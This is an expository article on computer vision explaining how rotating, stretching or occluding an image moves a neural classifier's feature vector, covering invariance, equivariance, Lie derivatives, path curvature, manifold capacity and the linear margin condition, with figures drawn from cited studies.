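# How rotation, stretching and occlusion move images in feature space, and how a robust classifier should respond

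## When is a changed image still close to the original?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "bus" or "handwritten 7". Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose numerical settings training adjusts using many example images. People generally expect the same answer when someone tilts a photograph, squeezes it a little or puts a thumb over one corner. Whether the answer stays the same depends on how far the change moves the network's internal representation of the picture. Measuring that requires a definition of distance.

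### From picture to feature vector

A classifier has two parts. An encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called the feature vector or representation. A second, usually much smaller part turns that list into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, write the encoder as a function $\phi$ that maps an image $x$ to a vector $\phi(x)$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the length of the list. In the simplest case, the score of class $k$ is a weighted sum, $s_k = w_k \cdot \phi(x) + b_k$, with weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ learned in training. A network computes its answer layer by layer, and the output of any layer can serve as a representation, so where the encoder ends is partly a matter of choice.

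A typical input image is 224 pixels square, the size used for the encoder in *AutoRASOR* (2026), a system for running electron microscopes. With three colour values per pixel, the image contains 150,528 numbers. CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs, reduces these to 768 in the version that *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examines, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without text, reduces them to 1,024.

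Two measures of closeness between feature vectors are in common use. Euclidean distance, $\|u-v\|$, is the ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

is the cosine of the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The two measures can disagree. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine similarity 1 but lie 5 apart, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a lower similarity, 0.96, and lie only 1.4 apart. Once every vector has length one the disagreement disappears, because then $\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) leaves out Euclidean results as equivalent to the cosine ones, and *AutoRASOR* uses cosine similarity because the training of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, places the features on a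 sphere.

Neither number means much unless the reader knows which encoder produced it. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes CLIP's vectors as reflecting concepts that language also expresses, and DINOv3's as reflecting visual structure and low-level patterns. The paper compared six ways of altering photographs and found smaller distances under CLIP than under DINOv3 for all six. In one case the distances were 46.5 and 96.8, on a scale that accounts for the spread of the data.

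### Rotation, stretching and occlusion

Rotation here means in-plane rotation, in which the flat picture turns about its centre. Turning the object itself, called out-of-plane rotation, brings new sides into view, and these cannot be recovered by moving the pixels of the original photograph. Stretching scales the picture by different factors along its two axes, which changes its aspect ratio.

Both operations are matrices acting on pixel positions. If a position is a pair of coordinates measured from the centre, the turn by an angle $\theta$ and the stretch by factors $a$ across and $b$ down are

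$$R_\theta = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{a,b} = \begin{pmatrix}a & 0\\ 0 & b\end{pmatrix}.$$

A program gives each position $x$ in the new picture the colour found at $g^{-1}x$, the old position that the transformation $g$ carries to $x$. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, write this as $gI(x) = I(g^{-1}x)$, where $I$ is the original image.

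Even modest rotations and stretches move some pixels a long way. A 10° rotation about the centre moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by $2\cdot 100\cdot\sin(5°)$, or about 17 pixels. It moves the corner of a 224-pixel square image by nearly 28 pixels and leaves the centre in place. Stretching the width by 20% moves a point 100 pixels to the side of the centre by 20 pixels, but doesn't move a point directly above the centre.

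Occlusion moves nothing. It replaces pixels, and a mask $m$ describes where, with $m(p)=1$ at visible positions and $m(p)=0$ at hidden ones:

$$x_m(p) = m(p)\,x(p) + (1-m(p))\,c(p).$$

Here $c$ is whatever covers part of the image, such as a grey square in a laboratory test or a lamp post in a street photograph. A 56×56-pixel square hides 1/16 of a 224×224-pixel image.

The deeper difference is whether the change has an inverse. Rotations form a group, which is a set of operations where combining any two gives another member, the grouping of successive operations doesn't matter, one member does nothing, and every member has an inverse. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) works through the example of rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Two rotations by 90° make one by 180°, and a rotation by 270° undoes one by 90°. Stretches by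 positive factors also form a group, since $S_{1/a,\,1/b}$ reverses $S_{a,b}$. A limited range of stretches, such as those up to 20%, does not, because two stretches of 20% make one of 44%.

On a pixel grid, most rotations can be undone only approximately. Quarter-turns are an exception because they move each pixel exactly onto another grid point. A 10° turn puts most pixels between grid points, so the program must round to the nearest one or blend the neighbours (interpolation), and anything that moves outside the frame is lost (cropping). Turning the picture back by 10° gives a slightly blurred copy with damaged corners. These losses come from storing pictures as square grids, and a wider frame and a finer grid reduce them.

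Occlusion removes information from the image. If two photographs differ only inside one patch, covering that patch with a square makes them identical, and no computation can recover which one it was. Soatto (2008) concludes in *Steps Toward a Theory of Visual Information* that a representation can in principle ignore a reversible change and still keep everything the task needs, but that processing an occluded picture cannot in general achieve both. Moving the camera around the obstacle can reveal what was hidden, but that requires a new photograph.

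### Why pixel distance misleads

The obvious way to compare two pictures is to treat each one's pixels as one long vector and take the Euclidean distance between the vectors, which requires no encoder. Suppose a black picture (every pixel 0) contains a white vertical line (every pixel 1) that is one pixel wide and 100 pixels tall. If the line shifts sideways by one pixel, it no longer overlaps its old position, so 200 pixels differ and the distance is $\sqrt{200}$, about 14.1. The distance is the same if the line shifts by 50 pixels, or if it is replaced by an unrelated line of the same length that doesn't overlap the original. An entirely black picture differs from the original in only 100 pixels, so its distance is 10. By pixel distance, the original is therefore closer to a picture with no line than to a copy with the line shifted by one pixel.

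Thin lines are an extreme case of a general problem. *Not just a matter of semantics* (2018) notes that shifting an image by one pixel significantly changes its distance from the original. In *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011) work out the case of a black disc of radius $R$ sliding over a white background. The distance grows until the disc has moved $2R$ and no longer overlaps its old position. After that it stays constant, so a disc just beside the old position is as distant as one on the far side of the picture. For small shifts of pictures with sharp edges, the distance grows roughly with the square root of the shift, so halving the shift reduces the distance by only about 30%.

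Pixel distance can also understate how much an image has changed. Blurring a picture changes its appearance a great deal but moves it only a very small Euclidean distance from the original. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) uses this well-known example to motivate its own proposal.

An experiment by Anselmi and colleagues shows that much of the raw difference between images comes from position and pose rather than from the objects in them. They rendered images of cars and airplanes from 3D models and classified them with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test image the label of the training image whose raw pixels correlate with it most strongly. When all images had the same viewpoint, lighting, position and scale, one training image per class was enough for good performance. The task was much harder when those factors varied. The variations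 included rotation in depth and changes in lighting, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of in-plane rotation.

One repair is to keep comparing pixels but take the smallest distance over transformed versions of the two pictures, which *The Canonical Distortion Measure for Vector Quantization and Function Approximation* (2019) calls the transformation distance. The shifted line is then at distance zero from the original. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) restricts the search to small transformations, and some such limit is necessary because, with full turns allowed, a handwritten 6 would land almost on top of a 9. The textbook also replaces the exact search with the tangent distance, an approximation that takes less computation and treats the transformed versions as if they lay along straight directions. The square-root behaviour that Nagaraj and colleagues describe is a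 reason for caution, since with sharp edges a straight-line approximation is inaccurate even over short stretches. The halfway point on the straight line between two pictures of a disc shows two faint discs instead of the desired single disc in the middle.

Another fix is to measure how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other, so that shifting a white pixel slightly counts as a smaller change than shifting it far. *Graphcut Texture Synthesis for Single-Image Superresolution* (2017) tried this "earth mover's distance" on small image patches and found that it was much slower to compute and changed the results only very subtly.

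The most common fix now is to measure distance between feature vectors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* found that the internal activations of networks built for classification correspond to human judgments of similarity, across several network designs. But *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports pictures with almost nothing in them that get high similarity scores under CLIP and DINOv3. The match is fragile, since ordinary JPEG compression lowers the DINOv3 score from 0.53 to about −0.03, but it shows that images can be close in feature space without looking alike.

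### Two kinds of neighbourhood

"The neighbourhood of an image in feature space" can mean two quite different regions. The simpler one is a ball: every vector within some radius $r$ of $\phi(x)$, in whatever direction. The other starts from the picture. Take all the versions of it that a family of transformations $G$ produces, which is the orbit of the image,

$$\mathrm{Orb}(x) = \{\,gx : g \in G\,\},$$

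and encode every one of them. The resulting set of vectors, $\phi(\mathrm{Orb}(x))$, is the part of feature space that the transformation actually reaches, and it is the neighbourhood that matters for a tilted or stretched photograph.

The sets of points produced by rotation, stretching and occlusion differ greatly in shape from each other and from the ball. Rotating the picture through a full turn traces a closed loop that starts and ends at $\phi(x)$, a one-dimensional curve in a 768-dimensional space. Adding the two stretch factors gives a three-dimensional set, which is still very thin by comparison. A 56-pixel square has $169 \times 169$ possible positions on a 224-pixel picture, so covering the picture with it produces at most 28,561 points. The ball extends in all 768 directions, and rotations follow almost none of them.

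Testing a classifier with small random changes to the feature vector can be a poor guide to how it handles rotation. Its answer may stay the same throughout a small ball around the original vector, but a 30° turn of the image moves the vector outside that ball. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* found that cosine similarity between the original and rotated images' features fell as the angle increased for every encoder it tested. A ball large enough to hold the vectors for every rotation of the image would also contain many unrelated vectors, possibly including those of other objects.

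Strictly speaking, the term "orbit" applies only to groups of transformations. Anselmi and colleagues point out that if two orbits of a group share an image, they are identical. A group's orbits therefore sort all images into separate families. Occlusion doesn't, because two portraits that differ only in the face become identical when the faces are covered. Limited rotations don't either, since the versions of a picture within 30° of upright overlap with the versions within 30° of a tilted copy without being the same set. "Orbit" is still a useful word for the set of all versions that a stated family of changes produces, as long as nobody assumes that these sets divide images into separate families.

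### Invariance and equivariance

A function $f$ is invariant to a family of transformations if its output stays the same whenever one of them acts on the input:

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and every } g.$$

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein describe an invariant function as one that collapses the whole orbit to one value. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) defines invariance for any finite list of transformations, even if they don't form a group, so the list can include masks and rotations within a limited range.

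The meaning of invariance depends on which function $f$ stands for. If $f$ is the encoder, invariance means that the feature vector does not move, so the loop of rotated versions shrinks to a point. If $f$ is the whole classifier, only the final answer has to stay the same, and the feature vector can move as long as the same class keeps the highest score. An invariant encoder therefore guarantees an invariant answer, but a classifier can be invariant even when its encoder's vectors move a good deal.

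Equivariance is the weaker demand that the representation change in a predictable way:

$$\phi(gx) = M_g\,\phi(x),$$

where the map $M_g$ depends on the transformation but not on the picture. Invariance is the special case in which $M_g$ does nothing. A clean example from Lenc and Vedaldi is HOG, an older hand-designed representation that records the directions of edges in each cell of a grid. Mirror the picture left to right and the entries of the HOG vector merely swap places, always in the same pattern. Nor does $M_g$ have to resemble the transformation of the picture. Quiroga and colleagues illustrate a case in which turning the input makes the feature map slide sideways, by an amount that depends on the angle.

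If the encoder loses no information, some map $M_g$ always exists, because we can decode the vector into a picture, rotate the picture and encode it again. Knowing that such a map exists therefore tells us almost nothing about the encoder. Lenc and Vedaldi ask instead for a simple $M_g$, ideally a linear one, that works for all images. They estimated such maps from data and found that most layers of the networks they studied change in easily predictable ways. Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016), in *Harmonic Networks*, seem less hopeful about rotation. The standard convolutional networks of the time applied the same small filters at every position, so shifting the picture shifted the features (except near the edges), but nothing in the design ensured a comparable rule for rotations. The two positions are compatible, since a map fitted afterwards can be a fair approximation even if the architecture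 doesn't guarantee it.

The simplest version of equivariance, in which turning a picture only turns its grid of features, failed in a recent test of DINOv2. *What DINO saw* (2026) turned pictures by 90°, encoded them, turned the resulting grids back, and passed them to a linear classifier that labels each part of the picture. If this version held, the classifier's score would not have changed. It fell from 0.762 to 0.456 (1 would be perfect overlap with the correct regions), whereas sliding the picture sideways with wrap-around left it at 0.760. Interpolation probably didn't cause the drop, since quarter-turns map the grid exactly onto itself. A more elaborate $M_g$ that also mixes the numbers within each grid cell might still have recovered the score.

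Full invariance inside the encoder can discard information that later layers need. Worrall and colleagues give the example of a butterfly, whose wings take only certain poses relative to its body. A detector whose internal features are invariant to rotation encodes a wing the same way at every angle, so later layers cannot detect a wing at an impossible angle. An equivariant detector preserves the angle, which later layers can discard if the task does not need it.

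## How do features move when an image is rotated or stretched?

When someone turns a picture slowly about its centre, its feature vector moves along a path through feature space:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \phi(R_\theta x).$$

Each rotation angle $\theta$ gives one point in feature space, and a full turn traces a closed loop. A gradual stretch traces a path that need not return to its start. Treating the movement as a curve lets us ask separately how far the feature vector has gone, how fast it moves, how sharply its path bends, and whether one rule predicts the movement for every image. An encoder can do well on one of these and badly on another.

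### A feature vector that moves in a circle

Suppose an encoder maps a picture turned by $\theta$ to the vector $(\cos k\theta, \sin k\theta)$, where $k$ is a whole number. With $k=0$, the vector is $(1, 0)$ at every angle, so the encoder is invariant. With $k=1$, turning the picture by a further $\alpha$ also turns the vector by $\alpha$, which is the simplest form of equivariance. With $k=2$, the vector goes round twice for each full turn of the picture. This suits a feature that records the direction of a line, since a line looks the same after a half-turn.

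| $k$ | Distance from start at 10° | At 90° | At 180° | Change of direction between successive 10° steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined (no movement) |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.41 | 2 | 10° |
| 2 | 0.35 | 2 | 0 | 20° |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 40° |

Distance from the start is the easiest quantity to measure, and *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* reports it indirectly, as falling similarities for rotated pictures. For unit vectors, a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2\cdot 0.9} \approx 0.45$, or an angle of about 26°. A similarity of 0.99 still means a distance of 0.14, so a vector can move noticeably even when the score is close to 1. Measuring distance only at certain angles also leaves out any movement between them. The encoder with $k=4$ would appear invariant in a test that used only quarter-turns, although its vector travels a full circle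 between one quarter-turn and the next. This is a real risk because experiments often use quarter-turns, which need no interpolation.

Speed, the length of $d\gamma/d\theta$, does not have that limitation. In the example, it is $k$ per radian, or about $0.017k$ per degree, at every angle.

Bending needs three points. Sample the path at equal steps, subtract each point from the next to get $v_t = \gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}$, and take the angle between successive differences:

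$$c_t = \arccos\left(\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right).$$

With $k=1$ and a sample every 10°, each step has length 0.17 and turns 10° from the previous one. With a sample every 5°, it would turn 5°, so a curvature figure means little without the step size. A closed path must turn by at least 360° in total (Fenchel's theorem), so 36 steps must turn by at least 10° on average. The circle with $k=1$ is therefore as straight as the path of a full rotation can be, unless the features do not move at all.

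### Does one map work for every picture?

A smooth path for one picture is not yet equivariance, which requires the same map $M_g$ to predict the movement for all pictures. Lenc and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 with five convolutional layers. They transformed a photograph, ran the network up to a chosen layer, applied a learned linear map meant to undo the effect there, and let the remaining layers finish the classification. If the map works for photographs in general, the error should return to that of the unmodified network on untransformed photographs, which was 43%. (The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 1,000 classes in this task.)

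| Where the map acts | Error after 90° rotation | Error after shrinking to 71% | Invariant channels, rotation | Invariant channels, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 75% | 61% | – | – |
| Layer 1 | 44% | 45% | 44% | 99% |
| Layer 2 | 46% | 48% | 11% | 27% |
| Layer 3 | 47% | 49% | 31% | 77% |
| Layer 4 | 49% | 49% | 26% | 98% |
| Layer 5 | 53% | 50% | 22% | 98% |

A linear map undoes most of the damage at every layer, though less completely at the deeper ones. Rotation and scaling differ much more in the last two columns. A channel is the grid of responses that one learned filter gives across the picture. The map first moves each response to its new place in the grid and then mixes the channels. Lenc and Vedaldi count a channel as invariant if it doesn't need the mixing. At layer 5, "98% invariant" therefore means that nearly every filter keeps responding to the same content when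 the photograph shrinks, even though the responses change places. That movement may be why the error is still 61% without any map. After a quarter-turn, only about a fifth of the channels are invariant.

Older hand-designed features follow a rotation even more closely. Lenc and Vedaldi trained a classifier to tell cat faces from dog faces using HOG, a representation of edge directions from the 2000s, and then rotated the test pictures. The classifier soon failed as the angle grew, but with a map to correct the features for the rotation, it performed almost as well at every angle as on upright faces. In a related test, each number in the rotated features could be predicted from just five numbers in the original features.

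Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, score the channels directly instead of fitting a map. Write $f(X)_c$ for the grid of channel $c$ when the input is $X$, and $S$ for a measure of similarity between grids. Then

$$\text{invariance} = S\big(f(gX)_c,\ f(X)_c\big), \qquad \text{equivariance} = \max_{c'} S\big(f(gX)_c,\ g f(X)_{c'}\big).$$

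The search over $c'$ allows for patterns that move between channels. Often one channel detects horizontal edges and another detects vertical ones, so rotating the image by 90° moves the pattern from one to the other.

For $S$ they use correlation, because cosine similarity depends on the average value of the vectors' entries. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have cosine similarity 0. Adding 10 to every entry raises it to 0.995 but leaves their correlation at −1. In a network trained on small photographs, layers with larger average activations tended to have higher cosine scores (a correlation of 0.63), but this tendency was much weaker for the correlation-based scores (0.11). A high cosine similarity between a picture and its rotated copy is therefore hard to interpret without the similarity of two unrelated pictures for comparison.

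In a seven-layer network trained on handwritten digits, equivariance to quarter-turns fell with depth until the last stage, where the network averages each channel over all positions. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance. The network had learned rotated copies of the same filter in separate channels, and few filters that respond identically at all angles. These layers were similar whether the network was trained to ignore the rotation or to identify it. The method is biased towards wide layers, because it searches for the best match and having more channels makes a good match by chance more likely.

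Quiroga and colleagues measure invariance separately for each activation. They record its values in a table with one row per picture and one column per transformation, and base their score on the variance of the entries. An activation is invariant to the transformation if it varies little along the rows but does vary between pictures. Without the second condition, an activation stuck at one value would look perfectly invariant. They found that the pattern of invariance inside a network hardly changes when the network is retrained from a different random initialization, but does change with the dataset and the transformation. Findings about rotated digits may therefore not apply to photographs.

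### Speed, and why shrinking the grid disturbs it

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure speed at the very start of the path. For a layer whose output is a grid, they turn the picture by a tiny angle $t$, compute the layer's output, turn that output back, and take the rate of change:

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0} R_{-t}\, f(R_t x).$$

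The Lie derivative is zero if the output turns exactly with the picture. Class probabilities have no orientation to turn back, so their Lie derivative is the rate at which they change as the picture turns. In the circle example, the derivative is zero for $k=0$ when the output should stay still, and for $k=1$ when it should turn with the picture. To compare networks, Gruver and colleagues square the length of the derivative, divide by the number of outputs and average over images.

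The measure has a useful property that distance lacks: it splits by layer. For a layer $f$ applied after a layer $h$, the chain rule gives

$$\mathcal{L}(f\circ h)(x) = (\mathcal{L}f)(h(x)) + df\,(\mathcal{L}h)(x),$$

where $df$ describes how strongly $f$ amplifies or dampens a small change in its input. The error of a whole network is the sum of what each layer introduces, after the later layers have amplified or dampened it. The contributions can partly cancel, so their sizes need not add up to the total.

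In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling, which reduces the grid to fewer positions, and from non-linear steps such as setting negative values to zero. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, the largest single source of error was the initial step of cutting the image into patches.

Gruver and colleagues trace these errors to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid turns into a false coarse pattern. For example, if a picture has alternating white and black vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, a layer that keeps every second column keeps only the white ones. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the same layer keeps only the black ones. Non-linear steps contribute to aliasing because they create new fine detail. Squaring a wave, for instance, produces one with twice the frequency. If aliasing is the main cause, the errors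 should arise in the same layers whatever the transformation. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost identical for shifts, rotations and scalings. These shares don't measure the total error, so they don't show whether rotation moves the features more than scaling does.

Across 410 trained classifiers, the more accurate ones had smaller rotation derivatives. Convolutional networks were not significantly more equivariant to shifts than transformers of equal accuracy, and the same trend held for rotation. Part of the link between accuracy and smaller derivatives may come from measuring the output as probabilities. A probability close to 1 responds weakly to a change in the underlying score, so a confident classifier's probabilities can barely change while its features move as fast as those of other classifiers.

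Bruintjes and colleagues found instead that, in their six large models, the convolutional networks were more equivariant in the intermediate layers than the two other designs, and that rotation equivariance in those layers had little relation to accuracy. The two findings can both hold because Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance to tiny rotations at the network's output, while Bruintjes and colleagues measured equivariance to quarter-turns inside the network. A training photograph is much more likely to be a few degrees off level than on its side.

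A small derivative for upright photographs also doesn't guarantee that features will move only a little over a 60° turn, because the derivative would have to stay small for the tilted images along the way. Gruver and colleagues found that networks were less equivariant on test photographs than on training photographs, and less still on medical images unlike either, so features could well move faster when photographs are already steeply tilted.

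### Does the path bend?

How easily later layers can use the movement depends on the path's shape as well as its speed. If the path is straight and the speed is constant, the next point can be computed from the last two, $\gamma_{t+1} = 2\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}$, but no such rule works if the path bends unpredictably.

Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015), in *Geodesics of learned representations*, tested how straight a path a rotating picture traces in feature space. They took two versions of a picture that differed by a 4° rotation and searched for the sequence of pictures between them whose feature vectors form the shortest path. Where several sequences tied, they chose the one that changed the pixels least. If an encoder turns gradual rotation into a nearly straight path, this sequence should show the picture gradually turning.

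VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, failed this test. The middle picture looked like a double exposure, with both end positions faintly visible, like the two faint discs halfway between two positions of a disc in pixel space. The network failed in the same way on an 8-pixel shift and a 10% enlargement. Hénaff and Simoncelli suspected the pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each 2×2 block, halving the grid in each direction without blurring first. They replaced this step with a smoother one that squares the responses, blurs them over a 6×6 window and takes the square root. The sequences then followed the true transformation closely. This evidence relies on judging the sequences by eye, but it suggests the same cause as the Lie derivative does.

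Later work on "perceptual straightness" applies the angle $c_t$ to video. Natural videos follow very crooked paths in pixel space. Even if a white line just moves sideways by its own width in each frame, successive frames share no white pixels, and $c_t$ is 120° at every step. Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that the paths are straighter in human perception than in pixels, and suggested that this helps people predict what comes next. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) tested whether neural networks also straighten videos, using models from 2022 or earlier.

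They showed each network the 12 short videos from the human experiments, which include rippling water and a person walking through a crowd, and compared the average angle of the paths in its layers with the angle in the pixels. Standard image classifiers made the paths more crooked than in the pixels. So did DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, although less so than a supervised transformer of the same size. Most object recognition networks with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered by tiny changes chosen to cause mistakes, made the paths straighter than in the pixels. Networks that label every part of a picture did not straighten the videos even with adversarial training, as one might expect, since their output has to follow the motion.

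In a test of two ResNet-50 classifiers on a separate set of videos, the adversarially trained one had straighter paths and steadier probabilities for the correct class. This comparison cannot establish that straighter paths cause steadier probabilities, because the two networks differed in their whole training procedure.

The measure itself is also limited, because $c_t$ discards the length of each step. If an encoder is almost invariant and its features move only by small random jitter, its steps turn by about 120° on average, so its path counts as very crooked even though the features barely move. Curvature is therefore informative only alongside speed or distance, and a crooked path at the end of a classifier could reflect either disorderly movement or very little movement.

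Harrington and colleagues also tested networks with an anti-aliasing filter and found little or no straightening, which seems to contradict the success of smoother pooling in VGG-16. But the tests differ considerably. Hénaff and Simoncelli studied small, controlled transformations halfway through one network, while the videos contain many motions at once and the reported angles come from near the output. The videos are weak evidence about rotation in particular. No encoder whose output depends on the angle can keep the path of a full turn straight.

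### From one path to whole objects

A classifier has to separate many such paths from one another. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) study object manifolds, where an object manifold is the set of all responses to one object under varying conditions. An orbit mapped into feature space is an object manifold, and so is the much more varied set of responses to all photographs of pandas. According to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024), good object recognition in both brains and artificial networks requires the manifolds of different objects to be well separated at the late stages of processing.

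Cohen and colleagues measure separability by how many objects a flat boundary (a hyperplane) can sort into two groups. They assign each of $P$ objects to a group at random and test whether a hyperplane in a space of $N$ features can put each object's manifold wholly on the correct side. This almost always succeeds when $P$ is below $\alpha_c N$ and almost always fails when $P$ is above it, where the critical ratio $\alpha_c$ is called the capacity. If every manifold is a single point, as it is under perfect invariance, the capacity is 2, so 1,000 features can handle about 2,000 objects. If each manifold fills an unbounded flat subspace of $D$ dimensions, the capacity is $1/(D+\tfrac12)$, so with $D=2$, 1,000 features can handle only 400 objects.

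Real manifolds lie between these cases. Their capacity depends largely on their effective radius, relative to the distance between manifolds, and their effective dimension. Rotating a picture always traces a one-dimensional curve, but bending can raise the curve's effective dimension by taking it through many directions. The circle in the example occupies two dimensions, while the white line that moves by its own width occupies a new dimension at each position, and a boundary has to allow for all of them.

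In AlexNet, the effective dimension of photograph classes fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. Cohen and colleagues also made manifolds from single photographs by shifting or shearing them. A shear slides each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height, which turns a square into a parallelogram. For the strongest shifts, the capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer. The drop in dimension contributed more than the drop in radius. Networks with the same design but random settings improved the capacity only slightly, so training accounts for most of the effect.

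The measurements on single photographs do not include rotation, but a small shear is similar to a small rotation. A 10% shear rotates the image by about 3°, stretches it by about 5% along one diagonal and shrinks it by the same amount along the other. The capacity of sheared manifolds rose towards the end of the network, much as it did for shifted manifolds, so a similar improvement is plausible for small rotations.

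### Where networks keep the angle

A shrinking manifold makes an object easier to name but its pose harder to recover. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that retain pose information. Their task, modelled on a classic experiment on people, is to decide whether the second of two pictures shows the same object rotated or a mirror image of it. They made 20,000 pairs for each version of the task, using cube figures, strings of characters, and table-top scenes with fruit. The cube figures and fruit rotate in depth, so only the text involves in-plane rotation.

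For every layer, they averaged the feature vectors of all image patches and trained a small classifier on pairs of these averages, leaving the encoder unchanged. They tested three sizes each of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and a transformer that Google trained on labelled photographs. Accuracy usually levelled off in the middle layers and declined towards the end. The transformer trained on labels did worst of the four families. For text, all the models had the necessary information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 still had it in the final ones. When the cube figures could turn freely in depth, only the largest DINOv3 had any success, around its 18th layer.

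Training on labels rewards a network for giving the same answer whatever the pose, which may explain both the weak results of Google's model and the decline near the output. But self-supervised training, which uses no human labels, is not enough to preserve pose. Mason and colleagues also tried a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and it failed at every layer. The four families also differ in training data, from millions of labelled photographs to 1.7 billion unlabelled ones for DINOv3, so the training method may not be the only reason for the gap.

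To succeed at the task, a network must tell an object from its mirror image as well as register rotation. An encoder could track the angle perfectly and still fail because it treats left and right alike. The DINO models are trained to give matching outputs for a picture and its mirrored copy, which could explain some of the decline in late layers.

Mason and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the angle. They projected the features of a cube figure, turned in depth through 360°, onto the two directions in which those features varied most. In layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, the points formed a smooth loop in the order of the angles, much like the example with $k=1$, but in layer 3 they did not. The plot omits all other directions, and a loop for one figure does not show that the same map would work for another.

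The success with text also fits the finding in *What DINO saw* that DINOv2's grid of features does not simply turn with the picture. If it did, the average over all patches would be the same before and after a quarter-turn, and no classifier could detect the turn from it. Since the text task can be solved from averaged features, the channels themselves must carry some information about orientation.

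### Stretching

These studies measure rotation, shifts and uniform scaling far more often than a plain change of aspect ratio. The nearest evidence comes from scaling, and a stretch can be split so as to show how much of it that evidence covers. Making a picture 20% wider is the same as enlarging it uniformly by 9.5% and then widening it by another 9.5% while reducing its height by 8.7%:

$$S_{1.2,\,1} = S_{1.095,\,0.913}\; S_{1.095,\,1.095}.$$

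The uniform part preserves every shape, while the other part turns circles into ellipses.

Shrinking photographs uniformly to 71% of their size raised AlexNet's error from 43% to 61%, compared with 75% after a quarter-turn. A linear map recovered most of the loss in both cases. The two changes are not equally severe, so the lower error does not show that scaling is harmless. VGG-16 failed to straighten both a 10% enlargement and a 4° rotation, and the same change to its pooling layers corrected both failures.

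The closest measurement for the part of stretching that distorts shapes is the "hyperbolic rotation" of Gruver and colleagues. Despite its name, it stretches a picture along one diagonal and shrinks it along the other, which changes the aspect ratio along axes at 45° to the usual ones. In ResNet-50, its error arose in nearly the same layers as the error from ordinary rotation and uniform scaling, so aliasing probably disturbs stretched pictures as well. Each layer's share of the error does not measure how far the features move.

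Results for uniform scaling cannot fill that gap. For small changes, the velocities of a feature vector approximately add, so its velocity under widening is half its velocity under uniform enlargement plus half its velocity when the picture is widened and shortened at the same rate. An encoder's features could therefore stay fixed when a picture is enlarged uniformly but still move quickly when it is widened.

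A direct measurement would apply $S_{a,1/a}$ for a range of values of $a$ and track how the features move. The values are best spaced equally in $\log a$, because successive stretches multiply. Such a stretch also pushes content out of the frame at the sides and leaves empty strips at the top and bottom. The experiment would have to account for both effects, since they would move the features even if the change of shape did not.

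## When does a move in feature space change the answer?

Whether a move in feature space changes a classifier's answer depends on how the last layer turns features into scores. A very small move can change the answer even though a much larger one might not.

### The margin condition

With a linear last layer, class $j$ has the score $s_j = w_j\cdot\phi(x) + b_j$. Let $a$ be the winning class. Its lead over another class $j$ is

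$$m_j = s_a - s_j = (w_a - w_j)\cdot\phi(x) + (b_a - b_j),$$

and its lead over the runner-up is the margin. Transforming the picture moves the feature vector by $\delta = \phi(gx) - \phi(x)$. The weights and offsets stay fixed, so the lead becomes $m_j + (w_a - w_j)\cdot\delta$. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

$$(w_a - w_j)\cdot\delta > -m_j \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

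Only the part of the move that lies along $w_a - w_j$ changes the margin between $a$ and $j$. Suppose there are two classes, the weight difference is (2, 0) and the margin is 1. The move (0, 3) adds $2\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 3 = 0$ to the margin, so the answer stays the same. The move (−0.6, 0) is a fifth as long, but it lowers the margin by 1.2 to −0.2, so the answer changes to the other class.

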